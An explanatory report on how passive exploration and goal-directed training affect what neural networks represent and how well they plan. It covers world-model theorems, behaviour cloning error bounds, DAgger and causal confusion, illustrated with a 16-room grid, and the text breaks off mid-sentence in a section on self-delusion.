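# How passive exploration and goal-directed training shape what neural networks represent and how well they plan

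## Two ways of training a network, and the four things that differ between them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training changes those parameters step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. What a network learns therefore depends on those examples and on how the loss measures error. Research on navigation, games and language models often contrasts two ways of setting these. In passive learning, the network trains on data it does not choose or influence, such as the record of someone wandering through a building. In goal-directed training, the loss measures how well the network reaches goals, either by comparing its output with examples that reach them or by rewarding its own successes. Researchers use this contrast to study what each kind of training makes a network represent about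 its surroundings, and whether practice at reaching goals produces planning that carries over to new goals and places.

A building of 16 rooms, in four rows of four with a door between every two neighbouring rooms, can illustrate most of the ideas. It has 24 doors, each usable in both directions, so there are 48 possible moves. Corner rooms have two exits, the other rooms along the sides have three, and the four rooms in the middle have four. There are 240 ways to pick a start and a different goal. The longest trip, from one corner to the opposite one, takes at least six moves, and 20 different routes take exactly six. Someone who picks a door at random in every room needs about 45 moves on average for the same trip. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid of this size to compare networks trained on random walks with networks trained on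 shortest paths.

### The vocabulary

Language models learn mainly by next-token prediction. A token is a word or part of one, and in the building it could be a room's name or a direction. The network reads a sequence and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is low when the network gave the actual next token a high probability. Behavioural cloning uses the same method for actions, training the network to output what a demonstrator did in a given situation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains an already trained language model to reproduce example answers.

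Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the correct answer with a reward, a number for how well things went. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard terms. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. RL looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the discount factor γ is at most 1 and can make later rewards count for less. A value function estimates the expected total from a given state onward under a given policy. Suppose entering the goal room earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. For a policy that always takes a shortest path, a room next to the goal has a value of 1, and the opposite corner, six moves away, has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

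RL methods also differ in where their data come from. On-policy methods learn from data collected by the current version of the network. Off-policy methods can also reuse data from older versions or other agents. In offline RL, the network trains on a fixed dataset collected beforehand, without acting in the environment.

The phrase "world model" has a narrow and a wide sense. In Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it means a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Studies of language models use it more loosely, for any internal information about an environment's states and transitions that the network uses to predict or act. This report uses the wide sense unless the context clearly calls for the narrow one.

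Planning means choosing an action by evaluating its later consequences. The overview distinguishes two forms. In decision-time planning, the agent uses a model to compare possible futures before it acts, takes the first step of the best one, and repeats. In background planning, the agent generates imaginary experience with the model and trains its policy on it, so the trained policy can act without searching. Planning is therefore hard to detect from the outside, because a quick correct answer may come from a search inside the network, from earlier planning stored in the policy, or from memory.

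Tom Mitchell defined inductive bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples, as quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025). *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) lists the network's architecture, penalties on large parameters and the training algorithm among its sources. Optimisation pressure is the push from a training objective towards solutions that score well on it. A network that has learned shortest paths for 200 of the 240 pairs of rooms may have stored 200 separate answers or worked out the layout. Both solutions earn a perfect score, so the objective alone doesn't push the network towards one over the other, and inductive bias determines how it handles the remaining 40 pairs.

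### What the labels bundle together

An experimenter who switches between passive and goal-directed training usually changes several things at once, and at least four of them could matter.

Training can differ in who or what chooses the data, which may be a person, a program that computes shortest paths, or the learner itself. To isolate this factor, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney trained two networks on identical batches of experience but let only one of them control the actions (*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

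The training data also differ in coverage, which is the share of relevant states, actions or solution methods they contain. Coverage depends heavily on which goals the data serve. A long random walk through the building uses all 48 moves equally often. Shortest paths from every possible start to the north-east corner never go south or west, so they use at most 24 moves. Shortest paths between all 240 pairs use all 48 moves but still contain no loops, wrong turns or recoveries from wrong turns.

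In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) varied the data while keeping the learning algorithm the same. One dataset came from an agent that was learning to make a simulated two-legged body stand up. The other came from an agent that explored the same body's movements without any reward. The experimenters then labelled the recorded steps with the rewards for standing, walking, running and flipping, and trained policies offline. Policies trained on the exploratory data scored 106 per cent higher on average across the four tasks. Exploring more widely does not always help, though. With a simulated robot arm, random actions produced better training data than all eight more sophisticated exploration methods, because those methods drove the arm into useless positions outside its workspace.

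The two ways of training also differ in what the loss scores. A network that predicts random walks is scored at every step, and in a middle room its best possible prediction gives each of the four doors a probability of one quarter. This loss rewards knowledge of which doors exist, but not of where they lead in relation to any goal. Imitation of shortest paths uses goal-directed examples, but its loss is also computed step by step. It penalises a network that is confident in one of the 20 best corner-to-corner routes when the demonstrator took another. A reward for arrival is the same for all 20, but after a failed trip it doesn't identify which turn was wrong.

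There is some direct evidence that this choice affects what a network represents. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Rubik's Cubes. Some learned to predict only the next action, while others also learned to predict the state of the cube. A probe, a simple classifier that tests whether information can be read from a network's internal activity, recovered the state more accurately from the second group. Those networks also gained more from RL afterwards, especially on harder cubes.

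Finally, the two ways of training can differ in whether the learner's own mistakes become training data. A network trained only on efficient routes can take a wrong door during a test and end up in a situation that no demonstration covered, so it hasn't learned what to do there. In ordinary RL, the same wrong turn becomes part of the next batch, along with the poor reward that followed. Learners that choose their own data often train on their own mistakes too, but they don't have to. For example, a network could choose pairs of rooms and learn from a perfect solver's routes between them, without ever seeing its own errors.

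The table places five common regimes by these factors. The entries describe typical cases, and particular experiments depart from them.

| Regime | Who chooses the data | Coverage | What the loss scores | Do the learner's own mistakes return as data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of random walks | A random process | Broad if the walks are long enough | Every next step | No |
| Imitation of shortest paths | A demonstrator or solver | Efficient routes only | Every next step of the solution | No |
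| Offline RL | Whoever collected the dataset | Whatever the dataset happens to hold | Reward | No |
| RL with reward | The learner's current policy, plus some exploration | Often broad early on, then concentrated on what the policy visits | Reward | Yes |
| Reward-free exploration | The learner | Broad by design | Novelty or coverage while exploring; any reward afterwards | Its actions do, though no outside goal marks them as mistakes |

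A training method can be both passive and goal-directed. Offline RL is passive because the learner has no influence on the data, and goal-directed because its loss is based on reward. Imitation of shortest paths is also both.

### Two common confusions

Much exploration is active and purposeful, although people often use the word as a synonym for passive experience. A random walk recorded by somebody else is both exploratory and passive. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that first explore an environment without any reward and must afterwards compute a good policy for any reward they are given. A random walk prepares them poorly, since in some environments it takes exponentially long to reach the important states. If an agent must make 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, and every error sends it back to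 the beginning, random behaviour needs about a million attempts. The paper's algorithm instead takes each state in turn, sets an artificial reward for reaching it, and uses reinforcement learning to learn how to get there. It then collects data with the resulting policies, so the exploration consists of many small pieces of goal-directed training. Preparing for all rewards also requires more episodes. In the worst case, their number grows with the square of the number of states, whereas it grows only in proportion to the number of states when the reward is known beforehand.

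In a more recent example, *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) let a language-model agent act in several environments and, at randomly chosen steps, replaced its usual task instruction with a request to try something exploratory. The agent explored on purpose, but the world model later trained on the record of its actions had no part in choosing them.

In the grid study by Baumgartner and colleagues, every network, including those that produced shortest paths, learned by next-token prediction, with no reward and no trial and error. "Goal-directed" therefore does not mean "trained by RL" here. A weakness in the shortest-path networks is evidence about imitating efficient routes. RL might not produce the same weakness, because it changes who chooses the data, what the loss measures and whether the network faces the consequences of its own errors.

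### What "more general planning" could mean

A claim that one network plans more generally than another can refer to at least four abilities, and success at one does not imply success at the next.

The most modest is to handle new start-goal pairs on a familiar map. An experimenter leaves some of the 240 pairs out of training and tests on those. The usual tool is a policy that takes the goal as an input, written π(a | s, g). Success rules out a memorised list of answers, but in the open building it does not show planning. A network that encodes the compass direction of the goal can go through any door that leads that way, and it will always arrive by a shortest path.

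Larger maps test whether a method scales. A five-by-five grid has routes of up to eight moves and straight runs of four, which are not possible in the smaller building. *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes generalisation across the states of one environment from generalisation across environments, and both occur in grid experiments. The network can store the map in its parameters if the rooms keep their names and places, but if every example has new names, it has to work out the layout from the walk it has just read.

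Blocked routes are a harder test because a sense of direction is no longer enough. When a few doors are closed, the shortest path may first lead away from the goal. The network must detect the closure, either from its input or by running into it, and then revise the route. Some experiments called detour tests measure something different. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined a transformer trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan, each labelled with its destination. In their detour test, a program overrode an average of three in four of the network's moves and sent the taxi along the legal street to which the network gave the lowest probability. All streets stayed open, so the test measures recovery from an unexpected position. The network made an illegal move on 25.6 per cent of rides.

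New tasks keep the environment the same but change what counts as success, such as visiting every room once or reaching the corner without crossing the middle. Yarats and colleagues tested new tasks of this kind, keeping the simulated body the same and changing only the reward. The term "multi-task" can mislead here because the overview reserves it for tasks that may differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards, as they would if some doors worked in only one direction.

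### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can prove, under stated assumptions, what any learner must represent or how much data it needs. For example, the bounds of Jin and colleagues hold for environments with a finite list of states, but large neural networks rarely work under such simple conditions. A controlled experiment can show that one of the four factors causes a difference if the other three stay fixed, though they seldom stay completely fixed.

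Researchers can inspect a trained network to see what information it holds, then alter that information to see whether the network's behaviour depends on it. An earlier team reconstructed a map from the Manhattan network's routes, found it incoherent and concluded that the network was far from having learned the true streets. Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the network and could read off 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also found a signal for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but mostly lost its ability to reach distant goals. Having a good map is therefore separate from navigating well, and neither behaviour nor a probe alone would have shown this. But inspecting one network does not reveal which feature of its training was responsible for what it learned.

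Comparing language models after SFT with models after RL comes closest to the systems people use. The four factors are also hardest to separate in this comparison, because the models often differ in data, loss and amount of training at once.

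## Theory: what prediction, value and goal-reaching each require a network to represent

A network can do a task perfectly while ignoring any differences between situations that never change the correct output. We can therefore find out what an objective requires by counting the situations that a perfect network must tell apart. The building of 16 rooms is small enough that we can count them by hand.

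### Counting rooms

If the goal is always in the south-east corner, a network that predicts where every door leads has to distinguish all 16 rooms, because no two have the same neighbours. A value function depends only on the distance to the goal, which runs from 0 to 6, so a network that computes it can treat the rooms as seven groups. An optimal policy can use just three actions, going east in the 12 rooms with an east door, south in the three rooms north of the goal, and stopping in the goal room.

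The value function groups together the two rooms one step from the goal, but the policy separates them because it goes east in one and south in the other. A network that stored only distances could not choose between the doors without knowing where they lead. An action-value function, usually written Q, avoids this problem by giving a value to every exit of every room. For the corner goal, it separates the rooms into 15 groups, merging only the two middle rooms that lie three steps from the goal.

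If any room can be the goal, the policy has to distinguish all 16 rooms. A network that used the same internal code for the kitchen and the library couldn't both stop in the kitchen and keep walking in the library when the kitchen was its goal. The same argument applies to every pair of rooms.

Values can identify every room with far fewer goals. Two are enough if they are the south-east and south-west corners, because the distances to them together fix a room's row and column. The variety of the goals matters as well as their number. If the two goals are in opposite corners, the second adds no information, because the two distances always sum to six.

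| What the network has to get right | Smallest number of groups |
|---|---|
| Which exits the current room has | 9 |
| Where every door leads | 16 |
| Distance to the south-east corner | 7 |
| Distances to the south-east and south-west corners | 16 |
| Action values for the south-east corner | 15 |
| One optimal policy for the south-east corner | 3 |
| An optimal policy for every possible goal | 16 |

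The open building makes a single goal unusually easy because so many routes tie for shortest. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) covers the case without ties. It considers an observer who knows nothing about an environment's transition probabilities and then learns which deterministic policy is optimal for some reward. With N states and M actions, the observer gains N log₂ M bits, enough to specify one of M actions in each state. This holds for any non-constant reward that depends only on the state. For 16 rooms and four actions, the gain is 32 bits. Fully describing such an environment's transition probabilities takes 960 independent numbers, so the optimal policy for one reward reveals only a small part of them.

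### What next-step prediction rewards

The standard loss for next-token prediction is the cross-entropy. For a sequence x₁, …, x_T it is

L = −(1/T) Σ log q(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where q is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The expected loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. In a middle room, a random walker picks one of four doors, so an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, remains however much the network knows. In a corner room the unavoidable loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

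Suppose the network is given the starting room and then reads only directions. If it ignores its position, the best it can do is give each direction a probability of one quarter, for a loss of 1.39 at every step. If it always tracks which exits exist, its average loss over a long walk falls to 1.13. To predict the next step, it needs to distinguish only nine sets of exits, since the four middle rooms all have the same four. But one step east from two of those middle rooms reaches a room with no east exit, while one step east from the other two reaches another middle room. A recurrent network, which carries a running memory from step to step, must therefore distinguish all 16 rooms. A transformer can reread the whole sequence at each step and work out the exits afresh, so in principle it does not need to carry the position forward.

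Tracking position helps prediction much more when the walker revisits rooms. Suppose every walk gives the rooms new names, and the network predicts each room's name after reading the direction that leads there. It cannot predict a room's name reliably on the first visit. But after moves east, south, west and north, the walker is back at the start, and a network that adds up the moves can predict the name with certainty, for a loss of zero. A network that assigns equal probability to eight earlier rooms has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08.

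In a long random walk, one step in three goes back through the door the walker has just used, and a network can recognise this return by remembering the previous room. To recognise a return by a longer loop, it has to combine several moves. Once the walk has covered all 16 rooms, every step leads to a room the walker has already visited. A shortest path never enters the same room twice, so training on separate shortest paths does not reward a network for recognising that a loop has closed, though it may reward knowledge of position in other ways, for example because the network has to know when to stop.

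### Models that leave things out

Exact prediction can also require a network to keep information that is useless for planning. If the building had a 12-hour clock that moved forward one hour at every step, a network that predicts everything it observes would have to distinguish 16 × 12 = 192 situations, even though the clock never affects a route.

Bisimulation is a precise way of removing such details. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probability into each group of bisimilar states. An algorithm can find these groups by starting with all states in one group and repeatedly splitting any group whose members differ in their rewards or in the groups they lead to, until no more splits are needed. For the corner goal, bisimulation removes the clock and reduces the 192 situations to 16. It does not merge any rooms, because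 for any two rooms, some series of moves ends at the goal from one but not from the other.

Value equivalence allows a model to leave out more. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman update, the calculation that derives the value of a state from the reward and the value of the states that follow:

(T_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)].

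Here r is the reward, p the transition probabilities and v any function that assigns a number to each state. A model with its own r and p is value equivalent to the environment, for chosen sets of policies and functions, if it gives the same update as the environment for every policy and function in those sets. The model can be wrong about where an action leads if the error cancels out in the sum.

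In the north-west corner room, for example, the east and south doors both lead to rooms five steps from the south-east goal. A model that swapped these two rooms would still compute every update to that goal's value function correctly. If the goal moved to the north-east corner, a traveller using the same model to plan would take the south door, away from the goal. Adding functions and policies to the two sets rules out more of these errors. If the sets contain every function and every policy, only a model with the true rewards and transition probabilities passes.

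Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should use it for this kind of model, and they present MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, as a successful example. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) makes the related point that conventional model learning ignores what the model is for and may therefore capture irrelevant aspects of the environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise describes a world model as capturing selected properties for a purpose. If the purpose changes, the agent may need properties that the model left out, as the swapped doors illustrate.

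### The theorem on general agents

An agent that must reach many goals can leave less out of what it represents. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for a large class of environments in *General agents contain world models*, titled *General agents need world models* in the conference proceedings. They use "world model" narrowly, to mean an estimate of the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

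The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and constant transition probabilities, where every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the complete state and follows a deterministic policy that takes the goal as an input. A goal can be to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also form sequences, whose length is called the depth, and they can offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The agent counts as competent up to depth n if, for every goal of at most that depth, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate relative to an optimal agent.

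Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the policy can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at a depth of 101 has an error of at most 0.075. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has about the same maximum error, 0.071, if that rate holds up to a depth of 1,001. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the first agent's error can be as large as 0.0047, almost five times the probability, so the agent need not have learned much about such rare events.

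The proof infers the probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose one door in the building is stiff and opens on 70 per cent of attempts. The agent is given a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can take action A first and then open the door on at most k of ten attempts, or take action B first and then open it on more than k of ten. Its first action shows which alternative it has chosen.

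The experimenter repeats this with different values of k. At k = 6, the first alternative has a 35 per cent chance of success and the second 65 per cent, so an optimal agent begins with B. At k = 7, the chances are 62 and 38 per cent, so it begins with A. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must switch at the same point, because either wrong choice would leave it with less than 90 per cent of the best possible chance of success. More attempts give a finer estimate, so the error shrinks with depth. The method does not require access to the network's internal activity, and the agent has to be competent only on these bets, not on every goal of depth n.

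Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can narrow down a transition probability from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for one-step goals. If the agent only has to be in the kitchen at the next step, it picks whichever door is most likely to lead there. It makes the same choice when the chances are 0.9 and 0.6 as when they are 0.02 and 0.01, so its choice shows only which door is more likely to work. Richens and colleagues also point out that the "model" in the good regulator theorem of 1970 can be a policy that takes the same action in every state. The theorem therefore does not prove that every successful controller must contain a model of what it controls, although people often cite it as proof of this.

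They also tested the extraction on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from trajectories produced by a random policy, and longer trajectories made them competent at deeper goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. But the average error of the extracted probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 4 per cent. In this experiment, the agents learned about the environment from passive exploratory data, and the goals were used to extract what they had learned. The theorem does not depend on how an agent was trained, so it gives no reason to expect better world models from goal-directed training than from prediction.

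### How much the theorem depends on its goals

An agent that bets well on how often a door opens has to know how often it opens, so much of the theorem's strength comes from counting such bets among the goals. A robot that can reach any room may never have faced a goal like "succeed at most six times out of ten". *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state. The extension makes the role of the bets especially clear because it holds even when all states look the same to the agent. After its first action, the agent can move at random, since it will eventually try the door often enough, and the only skill it needs is choosing the better bet at the start.

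Cifuentes also explains when the result fails. If goals are defined by what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an optimal agent can ignore the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal. Both conditions are common in practice.

The bets can be much simpler than in the original proof. Cifuentes replaced the counts with a choice between succeeding r times in a row and failing s times in a row. For the stiff door, three successes in a row have a probability of 0.34 and one failure has a probability of 0.30, so an optimal agent bets on the successes. Four successes in a row have a probability of only 0.24, so the agent then bets on the failure. Together, these two choices place the door's success probability between 0.68 and 0.72. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion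 to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n in the original theorem. Cifuentes also showed that the theorem covers policies with random choices, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit matters because an agent that always tosses a coin between the two bets achieves at least half the best possible success, but its choices reveal nothing about the door's probability.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the guarantee for every goal with a limit on the average failure rate, which is closer to what an experimenter can measure. The reasoning again uses bets. If the better side of a bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, an agent that picks the wrong side 10 per cent of the time loses 7.5 per cent of the best possible success. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, an agent can pick the wrong side every time and lose less than 4 per cent. An agent with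 a low average failure rate must therefore get the clear-cut bets right, but it can get the close ones wrong. One form of the result bounds the average error by about 1.73/√n + 1.5 δ̄, plus a smaller term, where n is the number of attempts in a bet and δ̄ is the average failure rate. Longer goals shrink the first term but not the second, so they cannot make up for a high failure rate as they can in the theorem of Richens and colleagues.

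Nayebi's approach also applies to memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the right bet depends on how the agent got there. If the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it must bet wrongly in at least one corridor. An agent with a low failure rate on such cases therefore has to remember the difference, but no theorem of this kind can show that it must remember a difference that doesn't affect any of its goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes a related limitation of earlier results, which assume the agent is given a label for its current task or environment. Without the label, the agent has to infer its situation from experience, and any knowledge of the world has to be stored in its memory.

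*World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that no agent can be competent at all goals in a world much larger than itself. It uses success on a small set of goals to certify that the agent accurately models the transitions those goals depend on. It makes no claim about other transitions, because an agent can fail from bad planning as well as from a bad model. On this view, a successful delivery robot would have an accurate model of the corridors on its routes and perhaps no model of the rest of the building.

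An agent's action values can also be used to recover the environment's dynamics. For a fixed action, each goal provides one equation that links the action's value to the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. With enough sufficiently different goals, one can solve these equations for the probabilities. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which this works for agents that learn action values without an explicit model. Its method, P-learning, also recovered accurate dynamics in several environments where the goals were far from meeting those conditions. The method does not apply to agents that see only part of the state or that do not learn action values.

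### Changed environments and causal models

So far the goals have varied while the environment stayed the same. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it has low regret, meaning close to the best possible performance, under a sufficiently wide range of changes to the environment. Such a model describes which variables influence which, and so how changing one affects the others.

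Richens and colleagues used an abstract example to show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. In a similar example, a lamp and a buzzer in one room always switch on together, at the same step. A table of transition probabilities records this, and an agent can use it to plan for any goal. The agent can't tell from the table whether the lamp triggers the buzzer or the buzzer triggers the lamp, but it needs to know this only if someone removes the lamp.

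### From what a task requires to what a network learns

All these results concern networks that already do their task well. They do not show whether or how gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters in training, produces such a network.

A trained network may hold much more information than its task requires. The corner policy needs only three groups of rooms, but if the input names all 16, the loss does not push the network to discard the names. A probe could then find every room's position even though the network never had to use it. Similarly, the theorem on general agents proves that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, as Richens and colleagues stress. An experimenter could also compute the transition probabilities from a gigantic table of the best first action for every bet, although the table does no planning.

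A network can also do well in training while representing less than it would need for perfect performance. In the random walk, a crude rule such as "expect a wall after three moves east in a row" gives part of the improvement in prediction that comes from knowing one's position. Similarly, the argument that a network must separate all 16 rooms applies only if the network succeeds for every goal, so it doesn't cover a network that has only memorised its training routes. Gupta and Leslie's cube experiments suggest that such incomplete representations occur in practice, since the probe recovered the cube's state less accurately from the networks trained only on actions.

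Simplicity bias, the inductive bias of gradient descent towards fitting simple patterns before complicated ones, could narrow this gap or widen it. A list of first moves for all pairs of rooms has 240 entries. The rule "compare the columns, then compare the rows" is much shorter and also covers pairs missing from training. Simplicity bias would favour this rule over memorising, but it would also work against learning the more detailed map that a detour requires. What counts as simple also depends on the network and its input. If the rooms have arbitrary names instead of coordinates, the network has to work out 16 positions before it can use the rule, so memorising a few routes may be easier at first.

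## Theory: what goes wrong when a learner from fixed data has to act

A network can predict recorded behaviour almost perfectly and still fail when it has to act. Once its own moves determine what it sees next, small mistakes can grow into large ones, and a cue that reliably predicted the demonstrator's actions can become useless or harmful.

### Compounding error and DAgger

Suppose a robot learns by behavioural cloning to follow a route of 50 steps, with a penalty of 1 for every step off the route. In the situations the demonstrator reached, the robot chooses the wrong action 1 per cent of the time on average. If each mistake took it off the route for only one step, its average penalty would be 0.5 per trip. But demonstrations of the route contain no examples of returning to it, so a robot that makes an early mistake may stay off it for the rest of the trip.

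*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound. If a cloned policy has an average error of ε in the situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each of T steps is between 0 and 1, the policy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. For the robot, that is 50² × 0.01 = 25. Its total loss also cannot exceed T, here 50, because it loses at most 1 per step. With an error of 1 per cent, T²ε equals T at 100 steps, so the bound gives no information about longer routes.

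The robot loses an average of 25 steps only if its errors come at the worst possible time. An average error of 1 per cent over 50 steps could come entirely from the first step, if the robot gets that step wrong on half of its trips. It then loses all 50 steps on those trips, for an average loss of 25. If it instead has a 1 per cent chance of error at every step and never recovers, its average loss is 10.9.

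DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, collects the missing examples. It trains a first policy on demonstrations, lets that policy act, and asks the expert for the right action in every state the policy reached. It adds the answers to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats. DAgger changes three of the four factors that separate passive from goal-directed training. The learner helps choose the data, the data cover more states, and the learner's mistakes affect what it trains on next, but the loss still measures agreement with the expert at every step.

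With DAgger, the extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant that does not grow with T, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of finishing the task if the expert takes over afterwards. In an open grid of rooms, a wrong door adds two moves, so u is 2 and the main term is 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1. If doors lock behind the robot, u can be as large as 50, and the term is 25 again. So the improvement from T² to T depends on mistakes being easy to correct.

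The two bounds also define ε over different states. DAgger's ε is the error over all the states that its successive policies reached. Those states may be harder to learn than the expert's route, so ε could well exceed 1 per cent. And DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions throughout training, so a recording of the expert is not enough.

### Does the loss have to grow with the square of the length?

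Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that imitation from fixed data need not be as bad at long tasks as the T² bound suggests. If the total reward for a trip lies between 0 and R, the clone loses on average at most R times the probability that it departs from the expert at least once during the trip. This probability is the same whether the clone or the expert is in control, because they visit the same states until they first disagree.

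If the clone's average error is 1 per cent over 50 steps, the probability that it makes at least one mistake on a trip can be anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent. It is 1 per cent if the clone gets every step wrong on one trip in a hundred, and 50 per cent if every bad trip contains a single mistake. With a reward of 1 for each correct step, the maximum loss therefore ranges from 0.5 to 25. The T² bound is correct for a given per-step error, but that error is a poor measure of how well the clone has learned.

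Foster and colleagues then proved that ordinary training with the cross-entropy loss controls the better measure. After n demonstrations, the clone's loss is at most

8R ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task does not appear in the formula, but it can enter through R and |Π|. If every step can earn a reward, R grows in proportion to the length. If the learner uses a separate policy for every step, the logarithm of |Π| grows in proportion to the length too, and the bound is quadratic again.

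Suppose a learner chooses among four actions in each of 16 rooms and can earn a reward of up to 1 at each of 50 steps. With 95 per cent confidence, 10,000 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 1.0 out of 50 if the learner uses one policy for all steps, but only a loss of at most 44.5 if it uses a separate policy for each step. Most neural networks use the same parameters at every step, so the first guarantee is the relevant one for them.

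The result requires a deterministic expert whose policy the learner can represent. For experts that choose actions partly at random, Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable, even if the learner can query the expert during training. If the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, the length of the task can again matter more, depending on how one measures the mismatch.

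Under the conditions of the main result, interacting with the expert brings no general improvement for learners that share parameters across steps, but it can still help in particular environments. For example, a state that the expert never visits may reveal which of two policies the expert follows. A learner that deliberately goes to that state can find out immediately. DAgger would not go there, because it only follows its current imitation of the expert.

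In experiments with a simulated walking body and the Atari game *Beamrider*, Foster and colleagues found that the loss did not grow with the length of the task once they scaled the rewards to the same total. Each imitator had the same architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. The loss did grow with length when the task was to close nested brackets in the right order, because longer sequences require a more complicated policy. Real demonstrators rarely meet the conditions fully, because people vary in what they do and often act on information that the data doesn't include.

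### Causal confusion

An imitator can perform worse when it is given more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can get a low training loss by braking only when the light is on. A network that has learned this rule never brakes when it drives, because the light stays off until it brakes. A network trained without the dashboard in its images has to rely on the road, and drives better.

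Past actions often mislead a learner in the same way as the brake light. If a driver switches between braking and accelerating once every 50 video frames, the rule "repeat the last action" is right 98 per cent of the time, but a car that follows it never switches. The rule is as bad as possible by the measure that Foster and colleagues use, because it does something different from the driver on every trip that contains a switch. Under their conditions, enough demonstrations would rule it out, but a learner might need a great many.

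De Haan and colleagues tested this in several control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input, for example as a small number on the screen. Networks given this information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks without it or failed completely. In *Pong*, they predicted the expert's actions on unseen recordings better than networks without the number, but scored lower when they played.

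Earlier driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, cited by de Haan and colleagues, had shown the same pattern. A network that was given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that was not, but it covered 46 per cent less distance and had almost twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied a lot, at 6.5 ± 5.7 with the recent path and 3.4 ± 2.6 without it. Still, a good score on held-out demonstrations is weak evidence that a policy can act.

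Some misleading cues remain however many demonstrations the learner sees. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may locate the cup by looking at the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl. A robot using this wrong rule can still imitate the demonstrations perfectly, so which rule it learns depends on the network's inductive bias.

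Most remedies use information from outside the demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of the input variables with the others hidden, which gives 1,024 candidate policies for ten variables. To find the right subset, they either tried some candidates in the environment and compared the rewards, or asked an expert about states where the candidates disagreed. Asking the expert took far fewer questions than DAgger. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs no interaction, but it requires knowing in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators were looking.

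### When a network mistakes its own actions for evidence

A demonstrator may also know something the network cannot see. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the consequences with a game in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The network learns from records that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

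In these records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. The network learns both facts, so when it plays by itself, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although its real chance is one half. It already copies the expert's visible behaviour perfectly, so more records would not fix this error.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. If θ stands for the box with the prize and a for the chosen box, the network calculates

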